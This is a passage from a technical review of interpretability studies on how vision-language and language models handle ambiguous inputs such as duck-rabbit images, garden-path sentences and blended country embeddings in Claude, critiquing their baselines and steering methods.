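The total is still well above chance, but most of the excess comes from the duck-rabbit and the Necker cube. The other four groups together have 25 of 43, against 21.5 expected by chance, and the probability of getting at least 25 by chance is about 0.18. The face-vase pictures show no sign of a second reading. The Schroeder stairs, a staircase that also looks like its own underside, had only four ambiguous pictures and eight controls for one of the readings, so that group provides almost no evidence for or against a second reading.

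The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many pictures really have both readings in the encoder. Suppose *n* of the 69 pictures have both and always pass, and half of the rest pass anyway. Then *n* + (69 − *n*)/2 = 50, so *n* is 31, or 45 percent of the pictures, compared with the 72 percent that passed.

Even that estimate assumes a base rate of one half for the ambiguous pictures, and that rate may be higher. Agate selected the rabbit features partly because they barely activated on these ducks, so new plain ducks might activate them more. The duck-rabbit is also usually a line drawing, while many of the controls look like photographs. If line drawings activate the rabbit pool slightly more than photographs do, for reasons unrelated to rabbits, all 12 duck-rabbits could pass together. The pictures would then not be independent, as the probabilities in the table assume they are.

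Agate leaves two useful baselines to later work. One replaces the pools with random features, and the other permutes the readings, for instance by testing the duck and rabbit pools on the face-vase pictures. That test would show how often an unrelated ambiguous drawing passes. Plain line drawings of ducks would be a better control, because they would differ from the duck-rabbit only in lacking the second reading.

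Finding both pools active would also not show that the two readings coexist, because Agate averaged over all the patches of a picture. The duck features could be active at the beak and the rabbit features at the mouth, which is roughly what Takatsuki and colleagues found inside the language model.

A missing baseline causes a similar problem in *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models whether a given object was in a picture. In 68 to 91 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer. But this happened in at least 95 percent of errors where the correct answer was "yes" and in fewer than 5 percent where it was "no". Middle layers that lean towards "yes" for every picture would give the same result without encoding anything about the object.

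Zhang also concludes that this middle-layer signal has no effect on the answer, because copying activations from a correctly answered question fixed none of 50 errors in LLaVA. But the copied activations always came from a question with the opposite correct answer. If the model had wrongly answered "no", it received activations from a run that also ended in "no", which were unlikely to produce a "yes". The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the model uses the signal.

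### Steering towards the other reading

Agate used steering to test how the pools affect captions, following a method from Pach, Karthik and colleagues. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), showed that setting a single feature to a chosen value on every patch could insert a concept into LLaVA's answer or suppress it. Agate instead averaged the directions of all 15 features in a pool and added the result to every patch vector, at six strengths from 0.5 to 16. LLaVA wrote one caption per picture at each strength. The test covered three groups and used only pictures on which both pools had been active.

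| Pictures | Steered towards | Captions naming that reading: unsteered | At strength 0.5 | At strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit (12) | rabbit | 0 or 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hidden face (10) | face | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Hidden face (10) | background | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Young-old woman (7) | young | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young-old woman (7) | old | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The headline result is that steering raised rabbit captions to 33 percent, which is four of 12 pictures. Two of the 12 already had rabbit captions at the weakest setting, so a 32-fold increase in strength added only two more. That is too few to show an effect specific to rabbits without a comparison that shifts the vectors by the same amount in a random direction. For the hidden-face pictures, steering towards the face raised the number of captions that named it from three to six, but steering towards the background never raised the count above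 its unsteered level.

The young-old woman is a drawing that shows either a young woman turning away or an old woman in profile. Steering produced 84 captions across both directions and all strengths, and none called her young or old. But the captions did change, and one at the strongest setting described exaggerated eyelashes and a large hair accessory like a feather. Agate argues that the signal must therefore have reached the language model, and that the language model keeps the caption uncommitted.

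A simpler explanation is that English has a single natural word that fits both readings of the young-or-old woman picture. A model could strongly favour one reading and still caption the picture "a woman", without mentioning her age. The duck-rabbit has no equally natural caption that covers both animals. The difference between the two groups may therefore come from how people usually describe pictures rather than from how the network handles ambiguity.

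The steering may also have been too weak. If the 15 directions each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length 1/√15, or about 0.26. At strength 16, the added vector is then about 4 units long, and each feature rises by 16/15, or roughly 1. Agate reports that the young-old captions lost fluency before they gave a definite reading, but the measured rise in improbability was at most 17 percent and the study allowed 20 percent, so stronger steering was still possible.

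The choice of features may also matter, because Agate selected them for how well they detect a reading, and good detectors are often poor at steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found this in the Gemma 2 language models. One feature responded reliably to the word "primary", but amplifying it did not make the text about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school". Discarding features with little effect on the output improved steering two to three times. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for several tasks and steering methods.

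Those results come from other kinds of networks or tasks, but Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used almost the same setup as Agate in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the same layer of the same encoder. They then showed LLaVA-1.5-7B a white image, set one feature to a high value on every patch, and asked for a one-word description. They counted a feature as good at steering if the word was close in meaning to the feature's label.

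Slightly more than half of the features that were easier than average to interpret were worse than average at steering (19.9 percent of all features, against 18.8 percent that were above average on both measures). So a feature with a clear meaning can't be relied on to change a caption. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that only 10 to 15 percent of features in the deeper layers of a smaller CLIP model were steerable. They measured the effect on CLIP's own classifications instead of captions, and they suggest that some features may work only together with others. Agate's average of 15 features would help in that case, though it would also weaken the effect of any feature that worked well alone.

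Testing the "young" direction on unambiguous pictures would separate these explanations from Agate's. If the direction made LLaVA describe a photograph of an old woman as young, its failure on the ambiguous drawing would be evidence about where the model settles on one reading. If it failed on the photograph too, the direction was inadequate, and its failure on the drawing can't be used as that evidence.

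The paper also classifies the young-old pictures inconsistently. Agate's abstract and steering section call them "force-balanced", while two earlier results sections call them "force-dominant". The forced-choice data support "force-dominant". Four of the seven pictures with a split of at least 70 to 30 were young-old pictures, and the only three balanced pictures were Necker cubes. Agate did not steer any Necker cubes, so it has no data to support the abstract's claim that steering can't flip force-balanced captions. The study shows only that steering failed on one group of pictures that usually get a clear answer when the prompt forces a choice.

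### Where the choice happens

Agate concludes more broadly that the encoder represents both readings and the language model selects one. Part of this follows from LLaVA's design. The encoder never receives the prompt, so when a forced-choice question turns "a drawing of a cube" into "a cube seen from above", the change has to happen in the language model. Under a neutral prompt, the conclusion is less obvious because the encoder could already have dropped one reading.

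The two studies indicate that the image encoder represents both readings of the duck-rabbit. Agate found above-threshold activity for both animals on all 12 versions of the image. The patch ablation by Takatsuki and colleagues is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold and shows that each reading affects the output. Its detailed results come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, not the model Agate used, but the two models share an encoder.

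The encoder may still determine which reading appears in the caption. If the rabbit pool were just above its threshold and the duck pool at full strength, Agate's classification would count both as active, even though the language model would only have to report the stronger one. The classification discards these strengths. If each pool were scaled to average 1 on images of its own animal, values of 0.9 for the duck and 0.2 for the rabbit would suggest that the encoder had largely determined the reading, while values of 0.6 for both would suggest that it had not.

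The two studies also suggest different accounts of what happens after the encoder. Agate describes a bottleneck in the language model, which implies that one reading fails to get through. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B the logits for both animals last until the output, so the model may commit to one only when the software picks a word. Agate took no measurements inside the language model that could decide between these accounts.

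Ma and colleagues intervened inside the network by amplifying what Agate calls perceptual-switch heads in InternVL3-2B. Accuracy on the same pictures rose from 29 to 42 percent, so for some of them the model must have had usable evidence for an answer it normally failed to give. This fits the view that readings get lost after the model has encoded the evidence, although the model was still wrong more often than right. The gain doesn't show that one reading had been suppressing another, since stronger heads could deliver more visual information of every kind. Despite the heads' name, the result also isn't switching in the sense used for people, because the researchers changed the network between answers.

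A more direct test for the young-old woman would combine Agate's two methods. The researcher would ask LLaVA the forced-choice question while steering the encoder's output, and would measure the gap between the logits for "young" and "old" instead of collecting a caption. If steering changed the gap, the encoder's features would be influencing the choice, and the neutral captions would merely have omitted her age. If steering left the gap unchanged, even though the same direction changed the answer for photographs of a young or an old woman, there would be good reason to think that the language model determines this reading by itself.

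## Garden-path sentences: a second reading in a language model

"The old man the boat" is a complete English sentence, though most people stumble over it. The first three words look like a noun phrase about an elderly man. The next word, "the", makes that reading unlikely, and the end of the sentence rules it out. "Man" has to be a verb, and the sentence means that old people crew the boat. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads the reader towards a parse that later words rule out.

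Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, describe what happens at the deciding word as a change in a probability distribution over parses. If *q* is the distribution before the word and *p* the distribution after it, one measure of the change is

D = sum of p × log(p/q) over all parses.

Suppose that after "The old man" a reader gives the noun parse a probability of 0.95 and the verb parse 0.05, and the next word, "the", changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. D is then about 2.4. If a word favours neither parse, the probabilities don't change and D is zero.

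Text is useful for detecting competing interpretations because the evidence arrives one token at a time. A researcher can measure the two parses of a sentence just before and just after the word that decides between them. This isn't possible with an image like the duck-rabbit, which is entirely in the model's input before the model produces a word.

A model's surprisal at that word, which measures how improbable the model found it, is poor evidence of how many parses the model holds, so researchers have to look inside the network. In the hardest common type of garden path, people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the deciding region, while GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested whether the gap arises because language models keep the correct parse in reserve. The researchers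 used networks that build explicit parses and limited how many each network could keep. Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small even when they removed the correct parse.

### Features for two parses

The first detailed study to do so was Hanna and Mueller (2024), *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. It examined the very small Pythia-70m and the larger Gemma-2-2b. The 72 sentences came in three types, and two of these had continuations that separated the parses well:

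- **"After the politician signed the bill"**: the bill may be what the politician signed, in which case a comma can follow. It may also be the subject of a new clause, in which case "was" can follow.
- **"The guitarist knew the song"**: the song may be what the guitarist knew, in which case the sentence can end. It may also begin a new clause, as in "knew the song was too long".

Hanna and Mueller took the difference *m* between the probabilities of the two continuations and looked for sparse autoencoder features that affected it. Switching off every feature in turn would be slow, so they estimated the effect of each one as

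effect ≈ a × ∂m/∂a,

where *a* is the feature's activation and the slope is an average over ten points between zero and *a*. They kept features with an effect above 0.1 and labelled them by hand. In Pythia, this left 65 features for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences.

Most of these features were word detectors in the early layers. One responded only to "the" and shifted the model's preference, even though that word favours neither parse. Hanna and Mueller count such features as shallow heuristics. Features in the later layers followed grammar more closely and responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

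To check the labels, the researchers switched the subject detectors on and the object detectors off at "bill", and altered the end-of-clause detectors. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite changes reversed its ranking on the guitarist sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held on about 7,950 further sentences of each type.

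In Gemma, the intervention on the guitarist sentences had a less clear effect. It raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and cut that of "was" to about one in a billion. This reversed the model's preference between the two, but more than 99 percent of the probability went to words the study did not track, so the model may not have adopted the other parse.

The selected features also leave out much of the mechanism. On a scale where 1 means the features reproduce the whole model's preference, Pythia's features scored 3.48 for the politician sentences and 0.20 for the guitarist sentences. A score close to 1 required many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand.

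### Were both parses active at once?

Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models hold both parses at once. Most of the active features supported one parse, but some supported the other. On average, more than half of the labelled later-layer features for each parse were active on the ambiguous fragments. These two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some fragments must have activated features for both parses.

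This result is less impressive because of how the features were selected. A feature that is never active has an estimated effect of zero, so it could not have made the list. The activations also come only from ambiguous fragments. A fairer test would measure the same features on "After the politician rejected the bill", where the bill has to be the object. If the subject detectors were just as active there, their activity on the ambiguous version would not indicate a second reading.

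A second experiment did include such controls. Hanna and Mueller trained probes to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun, and on ambiguous fragments the probes gave some probability to both parses. They usually did so on the unambiguous controls too, though there they mostly favoured the correct parse, so some of the weight on the second parse is probably probe error. The interventions are better evidence because they show that features for each parse can change the prediction. Like the patch ablations in LLaVA, they don't show that one reading suppresses the other.

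### What remains of the rejected parse

People often keep part of a parse they have had to reject. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, many say that the boy fed the chicken. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) found that both language models and people struggle with comprehension questions about garden-path sentences.

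Hanna and Mueller tested whether Gemma answers such questions with the same features it had used to predict the next word. Gemma answered 83 percent correctly for the guitarist type and 71 percent for the politician type, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The features that mattered for the answers overlapped with the next-word features by 0 and 0.2 percent. Many of the answer features just promoted "Yes" or "No". Ablating the next-word features changed at most five of 48 answers in any test.

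They conclude that the model neither repaired its first parse nor built a new one. That is hard to establish with their measure, which ranked features by their effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No". A feature that promotes "Yes" after any question will rank high, and may displace features that represent the sentence.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, looked instead for the rejected parse's influence on the next sentence. The study covers 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ding gave each model the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the fragment "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly the model treated "the baby" as the object of "washed" by comparing the probability of a comma after "baby" with that of a comma before "the baby".

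The missing comma and the choice of verb could each affect this preference. Ding therefore also used a verb that can't take an object, such as "slept", and versions with a comma after the verb:

residue = (hunted − slept, both without a comma) − (hunted − slept, both with a comma).

The model forms an object reading and then drops it only when the verb is "hunted" and no comma follows. The dropped reading still had an average effect of 0.72 in log-odds across 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds of treating the baby as an object. This was 76 percent of the effect of a sentence in which the man does hunt the deer.

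Activation patching traced most of the influence to the activations at "the deer". Ding replaced them with those from the comma version, in which the deer is already a subject. Across the nine models tested, an average of 37 percent of the residue remained. In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only about 1 percent remained, although the uncertainty range extends to about 20 percent. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" did not reduce the residue on average, and nearly doubled it in the two largest models.

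The two readings occur at different positions in the sentence. The activations at "the deer" come before "ran", so later words can't change them. The activations at "ran into the woods" reflect the corrected parse. The model uses both to predict later text, and in the largest models they push the predictions in opposite directions. The readings therefore compete for influence on the output. This differs from the suppression in rivalry models, because the object reading stays exactly as strong at its own position. It also differs from coexistence, because the readings are at different positions.

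The result also helps explain why comprehension questions revealed so little. In the ten models that answered the control questions correctly, sentences that drew more mistaken "yes" answers did not leave a larger residue. Gemma could therefore answer without using its earlier syntactic features and still carry the rejected parse into later text.

A statement can also keep influencing a model's answer after an explicit correction. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models gave Thursday more weight than they did when the first sentence was about a dinner instead. In most models, this influence reached the answer through later positions, including the correction itself, rather than directly from the original statement.

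### Words with two senses

Studies of ambiguous words mostly show how a network settles on a meaning. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared words such as "bank" in a sentence about money and a sentence about a river. In Qwen2.5-32B, the typical distance between the word's two activations rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones, even though the next-word predictions kept diverging. When the researchers swapped the late activations between sentences, about 95 percent of the ten most probable next words matched the sentence the activation came from.

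The model still distinguished the two senses fully in the late layers, although someone who measured only the distance would think they were merging again. Each sentence supported just one sense, so the experiment could not show whether both were ever active in the same run.

A network may also represent an ambiguous word with one general meaning instead of a specific one. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models on text in which each invented word replaced two real ones, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmalade", and "papango" for "mango" and "papaya". The models separated the two meanings of words like "structalade", but kept a single general meaning for words like "papango". This may only be because the text gave them little evidence to separate the two, since recipes use mangoes and papayas in much the same way. Researchers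 still need to rule out a single general representation before claiming that two readings coexist, because it could look like a weak version of each.

### How a tool can create or hide a switch

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that standard sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to text because they treat each token separately. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses an attention step to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens. The remainder is the "novel" part.

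They tested both methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B for 50 garden-path sentences written by GPT-5, each with an unambiguous control. For example, the control for "The old man the boat" was "The sailors man the boat". They compared the average codes for the subject, the verb and the object. For the autoencoders, the similarities differed strongly between garden-path sentences and controls, and grouping similar tokens tended to reproduce the misleading parse. For the predictable part, the similarities hardly differed, and the grouping matched the correct parse.

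Both results describe the same activations, so they differ because of the tools. The limit on how many features an autoencoder may use can create false competition, and it can also make a gradual change look abrupt. For example, an activation might turn slowly from a "noun" direction to a "verb" direction at right angles to it, while the autoencoder is limited to one feature. At 44 degrees, the noun component is 0.72 and the verb component is 0.69, so only the "noun" feature is active. At 46 degrees, the values are reversed and only the "verb" feature is active, so the reading appears to have switched even though the activation has barely moved. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that nearby activations must receive different sets of features if the limit is too low for the autoencoder to reproduce them all accurately.

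The predictable part can mislead in the other direction by hiding a real reversal, since it combines information from earlier tokens and tends to change slowly. Its stability could mean that it represents the correct parse in both kinds of sentence, or that it is insensitive to the parse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Lubana and colleagues did not test whether changing the predictable part alters how the model continues a garden-path sentence.

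A link between "man" and "the boat" also can't mean that the model understood "man" as a verb when it first read the word, because "the boat" had not yet appeared. The link must come from the later activations resembling the earlier one.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders with a better balance of accuracy and sparsity did not necessarily separate the senses of a word better. Choosing an autoencoder by these general scores is therefore not enough, and a claimed switch between readings should appear in at least two kinds of measurement, such as a linear probe and the model's probabilities for possible continuations.

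### Revision and switching

In all the garden-path experiments, the reading changes because a new word favours the other parse. This is revision rather than switching, and a graded belief would produce it without any inhibition. If the evidence stayed the same, as it does in rivalry, an ideal reader's belief would not change under Zhou and colleagues' measure, so any reversal would have to come from the reader's own dynamics.

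This distinction is less clear for models that reason in writing before they answer, because each word they write becomes new input. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote somewhat longer reasoning, on average, for garden-path prompts than for simpler versions of the same sentences. The model might have changed its interpretation in the extra text, but we can't tell from length alone.

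The earlier proposal to test for switching with neutral tokens would need a sentence that stays ambiguous, such as "I saw the man with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. A model could switch back to the weaker reading only if that reading remained available, and Ding's results suggest that it could remain available in the earlier activations.

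## Ambiguous evidence in the middle layers of Claude

In LLaVA, the evidence for the duck and the rabbit came mostly from different image patches. In Ding's garden-path sentences, the rejected parse and the corrected one affected later text from different words. Neither case shows how a network handles two readings at a single position. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. They gave the model a word that was part one country and part another, then followed it through the layers to see where the model settled on one country.

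### Global workspace theory

The experiment tests a prediction from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988 to explain which of the brain's contents people can report. In this theory, many specialised processes that we cannot access, such as recognising faces and parsing sentences, run in parallel. Contents compete to enter a shared store, the workspace, and a few get in at a time. All the other processes can then read them, so a person can describe and reason with them.

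In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped turn the theory into a model of neural circuits, describe entry to the workspace as "ignition". About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, the brain's response suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely. A weaker stimulus causes only a local response that soon dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold causes ignition on some trials and not on others, so the responses fall into two groups with little in between.

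The theory is relevant here because ignition would be a form of commitment. The theory concerns what a system can report and use. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), its summary for general readers, Anthropic writes that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

### Reading what a model could say

To look for a workspace in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues needed a way to find representations that the model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model says at that point or later. For the activation *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*, the Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector, at position *t*′, per small change in one number of *h*. The J-lens averages these tables:

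J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every position *t*, every position *t*′ from *t* onwards, and a thousand prompts of ordinary text. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and decodes the result as if it were the final vector:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, W_U holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities. The logit lens is the same calculation without J_ℓ. It works well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones, where the network stores information in a different form.

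Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the spider representation makes the model more likely to say "8", so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link the spider direction to "8". But few other texts ask about legs. Across a thousand prompts, the effect that remains is to make the word "spider" more likely at some point later in the text, so the J-lens labels the direction "spider".

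On the web prompt, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered "6". Such swaps changed the answer as intended on 70 percent of 50 similar prompts, so the lens often finds directions that the network uses.

The J-space is the set of vectors formed by combining a few J-lens directions, usually up to 25, with positive weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, and the network can use information without it. When the model was given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in the same language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish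 despite the same swap. An interpretation that is missing from the J-space may therefore still affect the output.

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through the network. J-lens readouts are mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to layer 92, a range the researchers call the workspace, the readouts contain abstract concepts that persist from word to word. In the last few layers, they mainly show the next word.

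### Part one country, part another

Every token enters a transformer as a vector called an embedding. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two embeddings:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

If A is France and B is China, the word is pure China at α = 0, pure France at α = 1 and an even blend at α = 0.5. The researchers tested each of 16 country pairs in each of 40 sentences, for 640 combinations, and moved α from 0 to 1 in each combination. They recorded the activation at the mixed word in every layer they sampled.

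Their main measurement does not involve the J-lens. At each layer, they drew a line from the activation for pure China to the activation for pure France in the same sentence, and calculated how far along this line the mixed word's activation lay:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|².

The share is 0 for pure China and 1 for pure France. In the early layers it rose roughly in proportion to α, so a word that was 30 percent France had a share of about 0.3. From around layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 for most values of α and jumped between them at a threshold. The jump stayed about as sharp in later layers.

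The researchers also measured how much α has to change for the share to go from 10 to 90 percent. If the share were exactly proportional to α, this change would be 0.8. The required change fell steeply between layers 21 and 42. It was somewhat smaller, and reached its lowest level in an earlier layer, for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens directions than for the part outside the J-space.

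The J-lens readouts changed similarly across layers. Neither country ranked high in the first few layers. The lens then began to show the country for nearly pure words, but still gave no clear result for evenly mixed ones. By layer 38, at least one of the two countries ranked high even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

As with the averages over duck-rabbit pictures, an average share of 0.5 could come from an even mixture in every sentence or from all-or-none choices that differ between sentences. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues examined individual sentences at the most ambiguous value of α for each pair. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares in the J-space had split into two groups near 0 and 1, while many sentences still had intermediate shares outside it. Somewhat deeper, the shares outside the J-space had also split, though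 less cleanly.

### Commitment or a steep graded belief

These results rule out a proportional mixture in the middle and late layers. They also make balanced coexistence unlikely there, but it takes a little arithmetic to see why. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of France and China, each scaled to equal 1 for the pure word. If the two directions have equal length and are at right angles, then

share = (1 + a − b) / 2.

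The share therefore depends only on the difference between the strengths. It is 0.5 whether both readings are at full strength, at half strength or absent, so the early layers' intermediate values don't establish how strongly each country is represented. Values near 0 or 1 are more informative. A share of 0.95 means that *a* exceeds *b* by 0.9, so China has a strength of at most 0.1 unless France is stronger than it would be in the pure word.

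It is harder to tell commitment from a graded belief that changes steeply with the evidence. The model never received mixed words in training. A sensible way to treat one would be as a noisy copy of a real word, and an ideal reader who did so would also show a sharp jump. Suppose that the two embeddings are a distance *d* apart, that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that both countries are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

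log odds of France = (d²/σ²)(α − ½).

If σ is a fifth of *d*, the log odds are 25(α − ½), so the probability of France rises from 8 percent at α = 0.4 to 92 percent at α = 0.6. This reader's belief is graded and correct throughout, and neither reading inhibits the other, yet a graph of the belief against α looks much like a switch.

The split into two groups does not settle the matter either. If small differences in context shift the threshold from sentence to sentence, a belief that changes steeply with α would produce the same two groups as an all-or-none choice. For example, if each sentence's share goes from 10 to 90 percent over a change in α of only 0.05, and the thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.1, about four fifths of the sentences will have a share below 10 percent or above 90 percent at the average threshold.

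The results therefore fit either commitment or steep graded belief from about layer 38 onward. As with the duck-rabbit, there is no correct probability to compare the network's belief with. To establish commitment, a researcher would have to remove the losing country's direction after layer 38 and check that the model's later answers don't change. Gurnee and colleagues report no such test for the mixed words.

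They also don't show that one country suppresses the other. For the J-lens ranks, they report only the country that ranks higher at each layer, so we don't know how the other country's rank changes. One possible contributor to the sharpening is that feed-forward steps in the workspace layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. But amplifying both readings equally wouldn't change their ratio. For example, tenfold amplification would turn strengths of 0.55 and 0.45 into 5.5 and 4.5. Some nonlinear step has to favour the stronger reading, and that step might be inhibition or a threshold that the weaker reading doesn't reach.

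Settling on one country at the mixed word's position also doesn't commit the whole network to it. At layer 10, attention from a later word reads the mixed word's activation at the same depth, where evidence for both countries is still present. Later words could therefore recover the country that the mixed word's late layers have dropped. A continuation that favours that country, such as a mention of the Great Wall after the network has settled on France, would test this in much the same way as the end of a garden-path sentence.

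It is also unclear how closely mixed embeddings resemble ordinary ambiguity. The duck-rabbit is a clear drawing with two meanings, whereas a mixed word is more like a smudged name that could be either of two. The network may just be cleaning up a damaged input. Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Janiak and colleagues that middle-layer activations stay stable over a range of blended inputs and then change abruptly. This earlier result supports the newer finding, but it also suggests that sharp boundaries are a general property of such networks rather than a specific response to rival interpretations.

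### Lists of words

Selection could be sharp because the workspace has room for only one item, which would prevent two countries from both entering it. Gurnee and colleagues measured the workspace's capacity by having the model read lists of 80 words and applying the J-lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in at least one workspace layer.

In a list of unrelated words, about six of the words already read were present at any comma, mostly recent ones, and the number didn't grow as the list went on. This total counts words across many layers. Only one or two were present in a single layer, so the network appears to hold more words by keeping different ones in different layers.

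When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers conclude that the network represents the shared category and that the individual words appear as a result. A count of active words can therefore greatly overstate the number of separate ideas. The estimate of about 25 active J-lens directions at a typical position may overstate it too.

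Words from the old category quickly disappeared from the readout after the category changed. When eight animals were followed by colours, colour words dominated the readout after the first colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block, lasted until the next block began, and then disappeared within a few words. If the category did not change, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the number of tokens since a word was read can't alone explain why it disappeared.

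Part of this apparent displacement of one idea by another could be an effect of ranking, as with TopK autoencoders. If 25 colour words outrank every animal word, all the animals drop out of the top 25, even if the animal directions are as active as before. Measuring the strength of the animal directions directly would show whether they had weakened.

The animals also remain in the activations at earlier positions, as the rejected parse does in Ding's sentences. Gurnee and colleagues note that attention can retrieve earlier representations, so the limit on current contents does not limit what the model can recall.

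### Two concepts at once

A separate experiment shows that two concepts can share a position if the task is undemanding. The model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens showed words for both concepts. Where one concept was among the top ten words, the other also appeared there 46 percent of the time. The rate was 53 percent in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts, so the concepts hardly excluded each other.

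The result changed when the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2. The fruit and the computed answer then shared only 9 percent of positions, compared with 29 percent in the control. They mostly appeared at different positions, with the fruit at "ook" and the answer at the next word, "on". The model usually did both tasks at some point in the sentence, though the share of trials in which the answer came near the top of the readout at any position fell from 95 to 72 percent.

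The workspace can hold two ideas at one position when they are compatible and the model is instructed to keep both, so a lack of room can't be the whole reason that a mixed word settles on one country. France and China are rival interpretations of the same word, like the duck and the rabbit in the ambiguous drawing. The comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive, because the citrus and animal concepts came from an instruction while the countries came from the input, and the experiments used different measurements.

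### What would count as ignition

Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space strikingly similar to the workspace in their theory, but they write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". In the first version of their commentary, they proposed showing a model a picture at increasing contrast. The early layers should respond more strongly with each step, while the J-space should stay inactive until the contrast reaches a threshold and then switch on. At the threshold, repeated runs should split into two groups. They also suggested asking the model to hold two concepts at once to see whether one impedes the other.

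Anthropic's researchers added the analyses of ambiguous words and paired tasks while Dehaene and Naccache were writing their commentary. In a later note, Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, and that the model does moderately worse at mental arithmetic when it also holds a concept. They still consider it unclear whether these limits resemble those of the human workspace.

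The country experiment leaves two parts of their proposal untested. The first is fading a picture, which tests whether a single candidate gets in at all. Blending two words tests selection between two candidates, because there is always plenty of evidence for some country. The second is repeating the same input. A transformer's forward pass is deterministic, so repeated runs would be identical, and the two groups that Gurnee and colleagues found consist of different sentences. Adding a little random noise to the early layers could make the runs vary, but a graded belief that changes steeply would also turn that noise into two groups.

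Dehaene and Naccache also point out that transformers largely lack the autonomous recurrent activity that sustains the workspace in the brain. They suggest that depth may partly substitute for time, and that the model's output provides a loop when it writes at length. Successive layers are enough for a network to settle on one reading, but not to keep switching between readings, as the rivalry models do. In the country experiment, the sharp boundary persisted to the later layers, and the researchers report no reversals.

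### What the J-lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues observed some competition, but consider it unclear whether it matches ignition in the brain. They have not identified the mechanism by which a concept enters the J-space. They also do not know whether the early layers lack reportable content or the J-lens fails to read it there. The country experiment helps with this last question because it does not use the lens, and the share still starts to behave differently at about the same depth.

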